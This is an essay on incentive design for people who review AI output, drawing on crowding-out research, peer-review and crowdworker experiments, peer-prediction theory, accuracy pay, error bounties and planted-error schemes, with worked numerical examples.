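*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 studies of performance at school, at work and in other settings, covering more than 200,000 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people also had incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. It predicted quality better than incentives did, but incentives better predicted quantity. When incentives depended directly on performance, intrinsic motivation predicted it less well.

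That last finding could mean that direct incentives crowd out motivation, or that they get unmotivated people to work almost as hard as motivated ones, so that differences in motivation matter less. Correlations cannot show which explanation is right. The difference between quality and quantity is still a warning for employers. They can easily count and pay for the number of outputs a reviewer processes, but the quality of the review depends on errors that nobody may ever discover.

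In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022) reviewed more than 100 earlier tests of whether pay crowds out intrinsic motivation and found mixed results. They also ran a field experiment designed to avoid the earlier tests' weaknesses, and its results did not support crowding out.

Health programmes provide more evidence from outside the laboratory. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, describe a review of 19 trials that paid smokers to quit. Paid smokers quit more often than unpaid smokers while the payments lasted, and did no worse afterwards. In the largest trial, at a workplace, the paid group still had a higher quit rate at the 15-month follow-up. Nine weight-loss trials found no difference after payments ended. College students paid to attend a gym went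 more often than others even after the payments stopped, perhaps because they had formed a habit.

Promberger and Marteau count a programme that works as evidence against crowding out, but the price effect could be hiding a loss of motivation by outweighing it. The results after the payments ended are therefore more informative.

### Paid peer reviewers

Journal referees do a job much like reviewing AI output. They read other people's work, look for mistakes and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Most do it unpaid, out of duty or interest, so they have a lot of intrinsic motivation that pay could weaken.

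Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to one of four groups. The first had six weeks to submit a report, the second had four weeks, and the third had four weeks and received $100 if they met the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took.

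The shorter deadline cut the median review time from 48 days to about 36, and the $100 payment cut it by about another eight. After the payments stopped, the referees who had received them were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline, which is good evidence against lasting crowding out.

The money had little or no effect on the quality of the reports, which the economists judged by measures such as whether the editor followed the referee's recommendation. It also did not change how often people agreed to review. The $100 rewarded only speed, which gave referees a reason to rush, so it is reassuring that their reports did not get noticeably worse. But an editor can follow the advice of a referee who missed a serious error, so this measure could fail to show that referees had become less careful.

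Newer trials had similar results for quality but different results for speed. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), by Cotton and colleagues, describes a trial at *Critical Care Medicine* that offered some referees $250 per review. About 53% of them accepted the invitation, compared with 48% of those offered nothing, and they took 11 days instead of 12. The quality of the reviews did not differ. *Fast & Fair peer review* (2025), by Gorelick and Clark, reports that *Biology Open* paid £220 per review and reached first decisions in under five working days on average, far faster than its usual process. That pilot did not assign referees at random, and the journal also required quick reviews, so the speedup cannot all be attributed to payment.

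However, the laboratory study *Does Incentive Provision Increase the Quality of Peer Review?* (Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács, 2013) found that material rewards tended to lower the quality of reviewing in a game modelled on peer review. The journal trials deserve more weight because they used real referees, but the game could measure quality more directly.

### Online workers

Anonymous workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk resemble many of the annotators who label data for AI. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) asked Mechanical Turk workers to put sets of traffic-camera images into chronological order, and paid them either nothing extra or between 1 and 10 cents per set.

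Workers completed more sets when each one paid more, but they did not sort them more accurately. Mason and Watts suggest this was because workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. This explanation does not involve lost interest. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, the payment rule mattered more than the amount. Workers who had to complete a whole puzzle to be paid did better work for less money than workers paid for each word.

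Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid workers bonuses for quality instead of quantity. One task was to proofread a text containing deliberate spelling mistakes, which is close to reviewing AI output. Workers who could earn a bonus for finding enough of the mistakes found more of them. The threshold for earning the bonus made little difference, but the bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice. Bonuses did not improve the transcription of handwriting. Ho and colleagues argue that paying for quality helps only if more effort produces better work. A second look at a page will reveal more typos, but it usually won't make an illegible word readable.

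The same limit applies to AI review. A bonus can make an annotator look again for a missed pedestrian, but it cannot give a reviewer the medical knowledge to spot a wrong dosage.

However, low-paid online workers do care about what they do. In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance in Crowdsourcing Markets*, Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) asked workers to find malaria parasites in images of blood. Telling them that the work was for a non-profit organisation could improve accuracy, while higher pay increased the amount of work they did but not its accuracy. The researchers found no sign that pay weakened the wish to help. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2013) hired about 2,500 workers to label medical images and told some of them that the labels would be thrown away. Those workers labelled as many images as workers who were told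 nothing about the purpose, but less accurately.

### Where reviewing fits

Promberger and Marteau find that rewards do harm when people already do a lot of a simple task without a reward, or when a more complex behaviour involves giving up some of their own interest for someone else's benefit. The second case includes parents who hurry to the day-care centre and residents whose support for a nearby nuclear waste site fell from about 50% to 25% when they were offered compensation.

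A bonus can make reviewing worse only if the reviewer was already taking some care. Radiologists and journal referees probably do take care, and the malaria and medical-image experiments suggest that some anonymous annotators do too. An employer can find out before offering a bonus by measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch on a flat wage.

Reviewing AI output is usually not interesting, so the puzzle experiments give little reason to expect pay to weaken diligence. The economists' experiments give more reason, because a careful check takes effort and mainly benefits a patient, a customer or the employer rather than the reviewer.

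A bonus offered to everyone on the same terms should feel less like control, and cause less resentment, than one that a manager introduces for a reviewer they distrust. A payment that seems trivial next to the work can be worse than none. An error bounty of a few cents is at particular risk of backfiring, because it sets a low price on something that a conscientious reviewer considers important.

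**Does the employer later withdraw the bonus?** A permanent bonus avoids the situation Deci studied, in which payment stopped, but many annotators move between projects with different pay rules, and an employer may run a bonus only as a trial. The $100 payments to referees did no lasting damage, but they rewarded punctuality. Paying referees to find errors might affect their sense of duty differently. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that the early puzzle experiments never tested whether students lost interest only in the puzzle they had been paid for or in other puzzles too. Employers face the same uncertainty when they pay a bonus on one project and expect the same reviewers to be careful on the next one without it.

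## Paying for agreement or for correct results

Employers rarely see how carefully a reviewer reads, so they pay for things they can count, such as matching answers or correct results. Either kind of pay can make careful checking unprofitable, even for a reviewer whose own motivation hasn't weakened. Careless work under such pay is therefore weak evidence that the pay has crowded out that motivation, until someone has worked out how much carelessness the financial incentive alone would produce.

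### Matching the AI

When reviewers are paid for matching the AI's answer, the price effect itself discourages careful checking. In the running example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a careful check takes 10 cents' worth of effort and catches 90% of errors. A reviewer who checks every output carefully therefore does $100 worth of extra work and loses payment on the 18 errors they correct. Even a reviewer who notices a mistake by chance earns more by leaving it uncorrected.

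### Matching other reviewers

The simplest way to pay reviewers by comparing their answers is to pay a reviewer whenever their answer matches that of another reviewer chosen at random. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) calls this output agreement.

Output agreement discourages unusual answers even when people judge independently. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or mediocre. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a mediocre one 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience can infer that the product is probably mediocre, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If buyers are paid only for matching the next buyer's rating, the disappointed buyer is more likely to be paid for reporting a good experience.

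Their solution is peer prediction, which scores each answer by how well it predicts someone else's. The organiser uses one buyer's report to forecast the next buyer's. After a bad report, the forecast gives the next buyer a 54% chance of reporting a good experience, and after a good report, 71%. The organiser then pays the first buyer according to the probability the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual report. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the disappointed buyer averages −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for a false good report. Buyers do not have to calculate anything, and honesty earns them the most on average as long as the others are honest.

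When buyers rate a product, for example, peer prediction assumes that once the product's true quality is known, knowing one buyer's experience doesn't help predict another's. Reviewers who see the same AI suggestion violate this assumption. If two of them copy the suggestion, anyone who knows one's answer can predict the other's exactly, whether or not it is right.

Gao and colleagues studied this weakness before language models were common, in peer grading, where students mark each other's essays. Reading an essay properly takes effort, but anyone can see its length and formatting at a glance. If all the graders base their marks on length, their marks will agree. Gao and colleagues proved that for any peer-prediction rule that works without advance knowledge of how graders' impressions are distributed, there are situations in which every grader would be better off if they all used the effortless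 cue. Rewards under such a rule depend only on the pattern of reports, so if the cue produces the same pattern as careful reading, graders who use it earn the same reward without the effort.

An AI suggestion is an unusually good cue because it is a complete answer and is usually right. In the running example, two reviewers who both copy it match on all 1,000 outputs. Two careful reviewers match on about 996, because each occasionally catches an error that the other misses. If only one is careful, they match on 982.

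Whether careful checking raises a reviewer's pay therefore depends on what the other reviewers do. Suppose a share s of them check carefully and the rest copy the AI's answer. Checking carefully instead of copying then changes a reviewer's chance of matching another reviewer by pq(2qs − 1), where p is the AI's error rate and q is the share of its errors that a careful reviewer catches. If q is 90%, careful checking improves the chance of a match only if more than 56% of the others are careful.

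| Share of other reviewers who check carefully | Change in matches from checking 1,000 outputs carefully | Payment per match needed to cover the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +14.4 | $6.94 |
| 75% | +6.3 | $15.87 |
| 60% | +1.4 | $69.44 |
| 50% | −1.8 | No payment is enough |
| 0% | −18 | No payment is enough |

A team of careful reviewers could stay careful at $7 per match. But if enough of them start copying, the others lose money by continuing to check. Experiments on whether people coordinate this way have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several in which participants reported honestly under peer-prediction rules and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

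Annotators can also agree because they copied from a language model that the employer did not provide. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarising task. They propose rewarding only the agreement that a language model's answers cannot explain. The employer first gets a model's answers to the same items. A worker gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on an item, and loses one if their answer to the first item also matches the colleague's answer to a different item that the model answered the same way. For workers who only copy the model, the gains and losses cancel out.

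Zhang and colleagues found that the method works against people who do some items honestly and copy or guess the rest, provided that careful human answers still correlate more strongly than copied ones after allowing for the model's answer. In their data, this held when the employer and the cheaters used the same model. They do not expect the method to catch every form of cheating. For example, it may miss people who work out an honest answer and then mix it with the model's.

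An employer who supplies the AI suggestion is in a better position, because it knows exactly what the reviewers saw. In the running example, with yes-or-no answers and careful colleagues, a careful reviewer would average about 0.032 points per output and a copier none. To make checking worthwhile, a point would have to be worth at least $3.15, or $30.93 if the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%. The employer's expected cost would stay near 10 cents per output, since copying earns nothing, but the reviewer's income would depend on a few rare outputs. If all the colleagues copy, a careful reviewer also scores zero, so nobody has a reason to be the first to check.

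### How shared suggestions inflate agreement

According to *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), it is already common practice in language technology research to report how often annotators agree and to treat high agreement as evidence of good labels. When annotators see AI suggestions, agreement can rise without any improvement in the labels.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers tagged each excerpt, some without suggestions and others with tags suggested by a language model. In the main experiment, on conversations held in New York, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's tags when they saw no suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they did. All five chose 8% of its tags without suggestions and 38% when the screen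 highlighted the suggestions in advance.

The suggestions also made the model look better. The researchers scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority answers on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed tags and wrong ones. It scored 0.47 against workers who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against those who had. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, enough to change what a reader would conclude about why people got vaccinated.

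These workers seem to have kept paying attention, since they took no less time than the others and failed simple comprehension questions about equally often. They may have found the suggestions plausible and looked less hard for alternatives, in which case a bonus for effort might not make them think more independently. The themes were also a matter of judgment, so accepting a suggestion was not necessarily a mistake. Schroeder and colleagues do not establish whether workers on a different pay scheme would approve suggestions more quickly.

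AI suggestions influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions.

An older experiment shows that such agreement can hide worse work. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), trained students corrected the output of two parsers, programs that mark the grammatical structure of sentences. The students had to explicitly approve or correct every word. The two parsers were equally accurate, at about 82%, when measured against annotations that people had made from scratch. Measured against corrected output from the first parser, the first scored 89% and the second 85%. Measured against corrected output from the second, the first scored 84% and the second 88%.

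Another student then compared the versions without knowing where they came from and, when they differed, preferred the human-made annotation between 57% and 64% of the time. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, when a reviewer had approved a choice that only one of the parsers had made.

Other studies found less distortion. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports some bias, but an annotator with suggestions and one without agreed as much as two annotators without them. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many wrong suggestions, including obvious ones, such as a label that treated a tweet about a fashion model in a protective suit as relevant to pandemic policy. The same study warns that students may accept more errors as they come to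 trust a program that is usually right. People probably resist wrong suggestions best when the mistakes are obvious, and better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes.

Agreement is a poor guide to quality when the annotators' errors have a common source. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies reporting good results from AI pre-labelling often measure quality by agreement, and that the errors left after pre-labelling are more systematic than those people make on their own. Majority voting reduces random errors but not shared ones. If three reviewers each miss 10% of the AI's errors independently, a majority of them misses only 2.8%, but if all three copy the AI, they miss every error and agree perfectly. Similarly, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports very high agreement among repeated answers from a language model and cautions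 that this alone does not imply good labels.

These papers document agreement as a measure of quality, not as a basis for pay, but it can easily become both. If a platform drops annotators who disagree with the majority, annotators have to agree with the majority to keep earning, even if no contract says so.

### Paying for correct results

An employer can avoid the copying problem by comparing answers with a trusted source. Gao and colleagues propose checking a random share of answers against a trusted evaluator's, rewarding matches on those and paying a flat amount for the rest. They proved that this needs no more trusted evaluations than a wide range of schemes that add peer prediction to the same checks. Under peer prediction, graders can earn rewards by all using the same cue, so the scheme must give them enough incentive to abandon it, whereas spot checks alone only need to give each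 grader a sufficient incentive individually.

Spot checks reward accuracy, though, and rewarding accuracy is expensive when the AI is usually right. In the running example, a careful check raises the chance of a correct result by 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018. To cover 10 cents' worth of effort, the reward for a correct result must exceed 10 cents divided by 0.018, or $5.56. At an error rate of 0.2%, it must exceed $55.56. Checking only a tenth of the results saves the employer work, but the reward on each checked result must then be ten times as large, so the employer saves no money.

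Most of this money pays reviewers for results the AI already got right. At $5.56 per correct result, a careful reviewer earns about $5,544 for 1,000 outputs, although only 18 of the 998 correct results needed the reviewer's correction. That comes to $308 for each error caught. At a 0.2% error rate, the amount per error caught is nearly $31,000.

Bastani and Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, an employer may rationally rely on AI alone, delay adopting it, or prefer a less reliable system, even when a good AI and a careful reviewer would do best together. The table compares three ways of handling 1,000 outputs, assuming that each remaining error costs the employer $400 and that accuracy pay is just high enough to make careful checking worthwhile.

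| AI's error rate | Review | Accuracy pay | Cost of remaining errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 2% | Careful | $5,544 | $800 | $6,344 |
| 10% | Careful | $1,100 | $4,000 | $5,100 |

The AI that makes five times as many errors is the cheapest choice because its reviewer needs a reward of only $1.11 per correct result. Careful checking takes $100 worth of effort with either system. If the employer could see that effort and pay for it directly, the better AI would cost about $900 in total and be the cheapest choice by a wide margin.

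Bastani and Cachon also find that employers benefit from AI that makes its errors in predictable places. If all 20 errors fell within a known group of 100 outputs, the error rate there would be 20%, and a reward of 56 cents would be enough. Reviewing only that group would catch the same 18 errors for about $54 instead of $5,544.

### Can a cleverer rule avoid the problem?

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem also arises under many payment rules other than a fixed reward per correct result. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e, which costs c(e) and catches a share q(e) of the AI's errors. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last and catches fewer additional errors. The reviewer knows the AI's error rate and the payment rule, makes the same effort on every task, and cares only about money and effort. Pay is never negative and depends on which final results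 are correct, and possibly on independent randomness such as spot checks.

Let x be the share of correct results and w(x) the expected pay at that share. A little more effort raises x by p·q′(e), so it is worthwhile only if

p · q′(e) · w′(x) ≥ c′(e)

The primes stand for rates of change. As p shrinks, w′(x), the steepness of the pay scale, has to grow. Theorem 3.1 covers linear rules, which pay the same amount for each additional correct result. For a reviewer indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that effort. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.2% multiplies this minimum by ten.

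Theorem 3.2 covers every rule under which pay rises with correctness, including thresholds and bonuses for overall accuracy. The minimum pay is C·log(1/p) for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, and it grows faster for one who dislikes risk. The same improvement in the AI raises log(1/p) by only 59%. But the minimum still has no upper limit, so it must eventually exceed any budget if the AI keeps improving.

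The proof of Theorem 3.2 requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer who knows the current rate can design a rule for it and pay much less for a while. Suppose the employer in the running example pays nothing per result but offers $150 if no more than two of the 1,000 final results are wrong. A reviewer who checks everything carefully has a 68% chance of the bonus and expects about $102, just enough to cover the effort. The chance drops to 27% for a reviewer who carefully checks only 90% of the outputs, and to almost zero for one who only glances at each output. The employer gets the same care for about $102 instead of $5,544.

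At a 0.2% error rate, $150 for a perfect batch would still work. But if the AI made only one error in 50,000 outputs, a reviewer who only glanced at everything would turn in a perfect batch 98% of the time, and the bonus would have to exceed $5,600 to work. Larger batches would postpone the problem. But to award the bonus, the employer has to establish whether all the results are correct, which is often the work it hired the reviewer to do. Careful reviewers would also lose the $150 about a third of the time through bad luck. In the meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues, rewards damaged motivation most when people who fell short received less than the full amount.

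Fines are another way out, because the theorems assume that pay can't be negative. An employer could pay a wage of $112 per 1,000 outputs and deduct $5.60 for each wrong result. A careful reviewer would lose about $11 and a careless one about $112. At a 0.2% error rate, the fine would have to be $56 to keep the expected deductions the same. But a reviewer could owe the employer money after an unlucky batch. The day-care experiment is also a reason for caution, because parents there came late more often once they learned from a fine what lateness would cost.

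Yin and colleagues say their theorem covers pay for agreeing with other reviewers. They treat the others' answers as external randomness, unrelated to whether the AI erred on a particular output, which is reasonable if the other reviewers work independently. If the others copy the AI, they are wrong exactly when it is wrong, so a reviewer who answers correctly on one of those outputs loses the payment. Pay then falls as the reviewer becomes more accurate, which violates the theorem's requirement that it rise. Under the theorem, careful review requires ever higher pay as AI improves, but when the other reviewers copy the AI, no payment for matching them, however large, can motivate care.

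### When AI makes the shortcut easier

Accuracy pay gets more expensive as the AI makes fewer errors. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, identify another cost, which can arise even if the share of good results stays the same. Their model is about work done with AI in general. A worker chooses high effort, which always produces a good result, or low effort, which produces one with probability g. The employer sees only the result and cannot pay less than zero. If the worker has no attractive alternative job, the wage for a good result must be at least

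(c_H − c_L) / (1 − g)

where c_H and c_L are the costs of high and low effort. The wage depends on the gap between the two costs. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both kinds of effort easier but reduces the cost of low effort by more, and they cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI mainly helped people reach an acceptable standard.

Suppose careful labelling takes 12 cents' worth of effort and careless labelling 6 cents' worth, and careless labels are right 80% of the time. To get careful work, the employer must pay 30 cents per correct label. AI then reduces these amounts of effort to 11 cents' and 2 cents' worth. Careful work is easier, but the required payment rises to 45 cents because carelessness now saves the worker 9 cents' worth of effort instead of 6.

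Fahn and colleagues show that a firm may respond by giving up on high effort and replacing a well-paid job that relies on judgment with a poorly paid one that requires only acceptable work. This can leave both the worker and the firm worse off than before the AI was available. It can happen even against the firm's wishes if the firm cannot stop workers from using chatbots on their own.

For AI review, their formula gives nearly the same answer as accuracy pay. A glance takes no effort and leaves 98% of results correct, so if careful checking caught every error, the required reward would be 10 cents divided by 0.02, or $5. A better AI shrinks the denominator, which raises the required reward. The numerator grows if accepting an answer becomes easier while checking it stays hard, as when annotators who used to write labels themselves now only have to click "accept". Once accepting takes no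 effort, it cannot get easier, and tools that help people check would lower the required reward. If workers have good alternatives, the wage has to match those instead, and AI can then reduce what the firm pays for careful work.

### Adding crowding out

None of these models allows pay to change how much reviewers care about the work. Yin and colleagues leave out intrinsic motivation, and Fahn and colleagues mention it only as one reason a worker might make a minimal effort without incentives. In both models, a bonus that is too small has no effect. If pay also crowds out intrinsic motivation, the same bonus can make reviewers less careful than a flat wage would, and this becomes more likely as the AI improves.

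The earlier example of a fixed loss shows how the two effects combine. Reviewers on a flat wage carefully check half the outputs, and offering any bonus lowers that share by 0.2. Here the bonus is accuracy pay, which also raises the share through the price effect. In some calculations, Yin and colleagues assume that effort e costs ½e², so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. If e is the share of outputs a reviewer checks carefully and costs are in dollars, each dollar of reward raises the share by 0.018, which is how much a careful check improves the chance of a correct result. Effort therefore rises gradually with the reward, unlike in the running example, where every check takes the same 10 cents' worth of effort.

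A reward of R dollars thus changes the share by −0.2 + 0.018R. To increase the share, the reward must exceed 0.2/0.018, or $11.11 per correct result. At an error rate of 0.2%, each dollar adds 0.0018, and the break-even reward is $111.11.

| Reward per correct result | Share checked carefully at a 2% error rate | Share checked carefully at a 0.2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| $1 | 32% | 30% |
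| $11.11 | 50% | 32% |
| $20 | 66% | 34% |
| $111.11 | 100% | 50% |

The same $20 reward, given to the same reviewers, helps with the older AI and backfires with the newer one. An employer who tested the bonus before upgrading the AI would have good evidence that it worked and could keep it after it had become harmful. Reviewers' sense of duty also becomes more valuable as AI improves, because it doesn't depend on how often a check changes the result, and replacing it with money becomes more expensive.

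This calculation is untested. It assumes that reviewers have some motivation to lose, so it does not apply to an annotator who only glances at the outputs anyway. It also assumes that the loss is fixed. Gneezy and Rustichini's test results are consistent with a fixed loss, but they could be due to chance.

Reviewers must also respond to what a careful check is worth on average, which requires a fairly accurate idea of the AI's error rate. A reviewer who takes more care simply because a correct answer pays $20 would not become less careful after an AI upgrade they hadn't noticed. Finally, the fixed loss must stay the same as errors become rarer. It could shrink if reviewers see generous pay for easy work as a sign of trust, or grow if they come to feel that their checking is pointless.

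An employer could test the prediction by randomly assigning reviewers to a flat wage or a modest accuracy bonus, and to an AI that makes frequent or rare errors. The prediction holds if the bonus makes reviewers check less carefully when errors are rare.

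## Paying for errors caught, real or planted

Accuracy pay is expensive because most of the money goes to reviewers for answers the AI already got right. An error bounty avoids that expense, but it gives reviewers a reason to flag correct outputs and makes their income depend on how often the AI fails. Employers can avoid some of these problems by planting errors and paying reviewers to find them.

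### What a bounty costs

In the running example, a bounty must exceed $5.56 to make careful checking worthwhile, just as accuracy pay must. But the employer pays the bounty on only about 18 of 1,000 outputs, for a total of $100, compared with $5,544 for accuracy pay. The bounties average 10 cents per output, which equals the value the reviewer places on the effort of checking it.

Better AI does not raise this total. If errors become ten times rarer, the bounty has to be ten times larger, but reviewers earn it a tenth as often. In the theorems by Yin and colleagues, the required pay grows without limit. Those theorems do not cover bounties, because a bounty depends on whether the AI made a mistake, not only on whether the final result is correct.

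The $100 is an average, though, and a reviewer's income depends more on luck as errors become rarer. The table shows this for a reviewer who carefully checks 1,000 outputs, assuming that errors occur independently.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bounty that works | Average number of bounties | Chance of earning none | Smallest bounty for a cautious reviewer | Average cost with a cautious reviewer |
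|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.56 | 18 | Almost zero | $5.57 | $100 |
| 0.2% | $55.56 | 1.8 | 17% | $57.16 | $103 |
| 0.02% | $555.56 | 0.18 | 84% | $811 | $146 |
| 0.01% | $1,111.11 | 0.09 | 91% | No bounty is enough | – |

The last two columns use a standard formula for dislike of risk, from the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An income of w dollars is worth −e^(−rw) to a person, and a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. The cautious reviewer has an r of 0.001, a mild dislike of risk, and would value an even chance of $200 or nothing at $95. Even so, once only one output in 10,000 is wrong, no bounty is large enough to make checking worthwhile for them. Each extra dollar of bounty is worth less to them than the last, so raising the bounty cannot keep making up for a smaller chance of earning it.

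The employer must also find out which flags are right. This takes less work than accuracy pay does, because accuracy pay requires the correct answer to every output that could earn a payment. But suppose a careful reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the correct outputs, and an expert charges $5 to check each flag. At a 2% error rate, the expert checks about 28 flags for $139, which is more than the bounties cost. At a 0.2% error rate, the expert checks 12 flags, fewer than two of which are right, so the cost of confirming each error rises from about $8 to $33. Nobody checks the outputs that reviewers accept, so the employer never learns how many errors the reviewers missed.

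### Flagging more and seeing better

A reviewer who flags all 1,000 outputs without reading them collects a $5.56 bounty on each of the 20 errors, for a total of $111. The careful reviewer earns $100 for $100 worth of work.

Signal detection theory gives the general rule. A reviewer has some evidence about an output, such as a total that looks too high. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the output were wrong than if it were right. A reviewer who wants the highest expected payoff should flag the output when this ratio is at least

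β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(V_accept − V_false alarm) / (V_catch − V_miss)]

where p is the AI's error rate and the four values of V are what the reviewer gets for accepting a correct output, raising a false alarm, catching an error and missing one. The left-hand fraction is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. The right-hand fraction compares what is at stake on a correct output with what is at stake on a wrong one.

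Accuracy pay has equal stakes, because a false alarm and a miss each cost the reviewer one payment. At a 2% error rate, β is therefore 0.98/0.02, or 49. The reviewer should overrule the AI only on evidence that is at least 49 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right, which means being at least 50% sure that the AI erred. A bounty with no penalty for false alarms pays nothing for a correct output, whether the reviewer accepts it or flags it. The right-hand fraction and β are then both zero, so the reviewer should flag everything.

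An employer can prevent this by charging for false alarms. With a $5.56 bounty, a charge of just over 11 cents makes it unprofitable to flag outputs unread. The charge can also align the reviewer's threshold with the employer's. If a missed error costs the employer $400 and a false alarm $20, the employer's best threshold is 49 × 20/400, or 2.45. The reviewer will use the same threshold if the charge and the bounty are in the same ratio as those costs, which makes the charge 28 cents. The bounty and the charge have to rise together as the AI improves.

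Paying reviewers for the errors they catch changes how readily they flag things, but not necessarily how carefully they read. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a language model's ratings of teaching videos, including some errors the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose a bounty raised the catch rate to 60% and the false alarm rate to 19%. Signal detection theory usually assumes that the evidence of error follows bell curves of equal width for correct and incorrect ratings. On that assumption, the experts would be no better at telling the two apart and would just be flagging on weaker evidence. In 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, they would catch about three more errors and raise about 88 more false alarms.

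Paying for caught errors also requires defining what counts as a catch. The experts in *EduPanel* often expressed doubt about a planted error without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. A bounty for flags would have paid reviewers for many doubts that never changed a result.

### Errors that the bounty does not cover

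Most review jobs involve more than one kind of error, and some kinds are hard to confirm. A reviewer of AI-written reports might have to find wrong figures, which an expert can verify quickly, as well as misleading omissions, which are often open to long dispute. A bounty will naturally cover the figures because they are easier to confirm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed jobs like this. In the main version of their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total attention given. More pay for one task then draws attention away from the others, because each hour spent on them means giving up more money. So the harder it is to measure performance on the other tasks, the weaker the incentive should be on the task that the employer can measure. The best contract may be a fixed wage, even if good measures of one task exist and workers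 respond strongly to pay. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In a hypothetical example, a batch contains 10 wrong figures and 10 misleading omissions, and a reviewer on a flat wage catches 5 of each. With a bounty for wrong figures, the reviewer catches 9 of those but only 2 omissions. The employer sees the number of wrong figures caught nearly double. But if a missed wrong figure does 1 unit of harm and a missed omission does 2, the total harm from missed errors rises from 15 units to 17.

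A reviewer who catches fewer omissions during the bounty only because they have less time to look for them should go back to catching 5 when it ends. Someone who looked only at the omissions might mistake the drop for crowding out.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways around the problem. An employer can divide the work, so that one reviewer checks figures for a bounty and another reads for omissions on a fixed wage. Or it can remove whatever competes with the neglected task, which for reviewers might mean dropping a speed target instead of adding a bonus for care. But a fixed wage produces careful reading only from people who would do some of it without a bonus. Intrinsic motivation therefore matters most for the errors that are hardest to verify, where a bounty cannot easily replace it.

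### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in AI output and pay reviewers to correct them. For each output, the employer replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one with probability ρ, and knows what the right answer is. Otherwise the reviewer sees the AI's ordinary output. The reviewer knows ρ but not which outputs contain planted errors, and earns a bonus b for each planted error they correct.

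Their Theorem 4.1 states that a rational reviewer then chooses an effort level e* at which

ρ · μ(b) · q′(e*) = c′(e*)

Here μ(b) is how much the reviewer values the bonus, q′ is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′ is the burden of that extra effort. The left side is the expected gain from trying slightly harder, and the right side is the burden of doing so. The AI's own error rate, p, does not appear on either side. The reviewer has to decide how hard to look before knowing whether an output contains a planted error, so every output gets the same effort, including those with real AI mistakes.

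In the simplest case, the chance of catching an error equals the effort (q(e) = e), effort costs the reviewer ½e², and the reviewer is indifferent to risk. The formula then reduces to e* = ρb. With a planting rate of 5% and a bonus of 10 units, effort is 0.5, so the reviewer catches half of all errors, planted or real. The employer pays an average of 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 units per output, half of which covers the reviewer's cost of effort and half of which is profit. A bounty on real errors alone would have to be 25 units to produce the same effort at a 2% error rate, and 250 units at 0.2%.

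A planting rate of 2.5% with a bonus of 20 would produce the same effort for the same average bonus. Planting fewer errors reduces the expense of making them, which Yin and colleagues include as a separate cost, and wastes fewer of the reviewer's checks on outputs whose answers the employer already has. But it makes the reviewer's income less steady.

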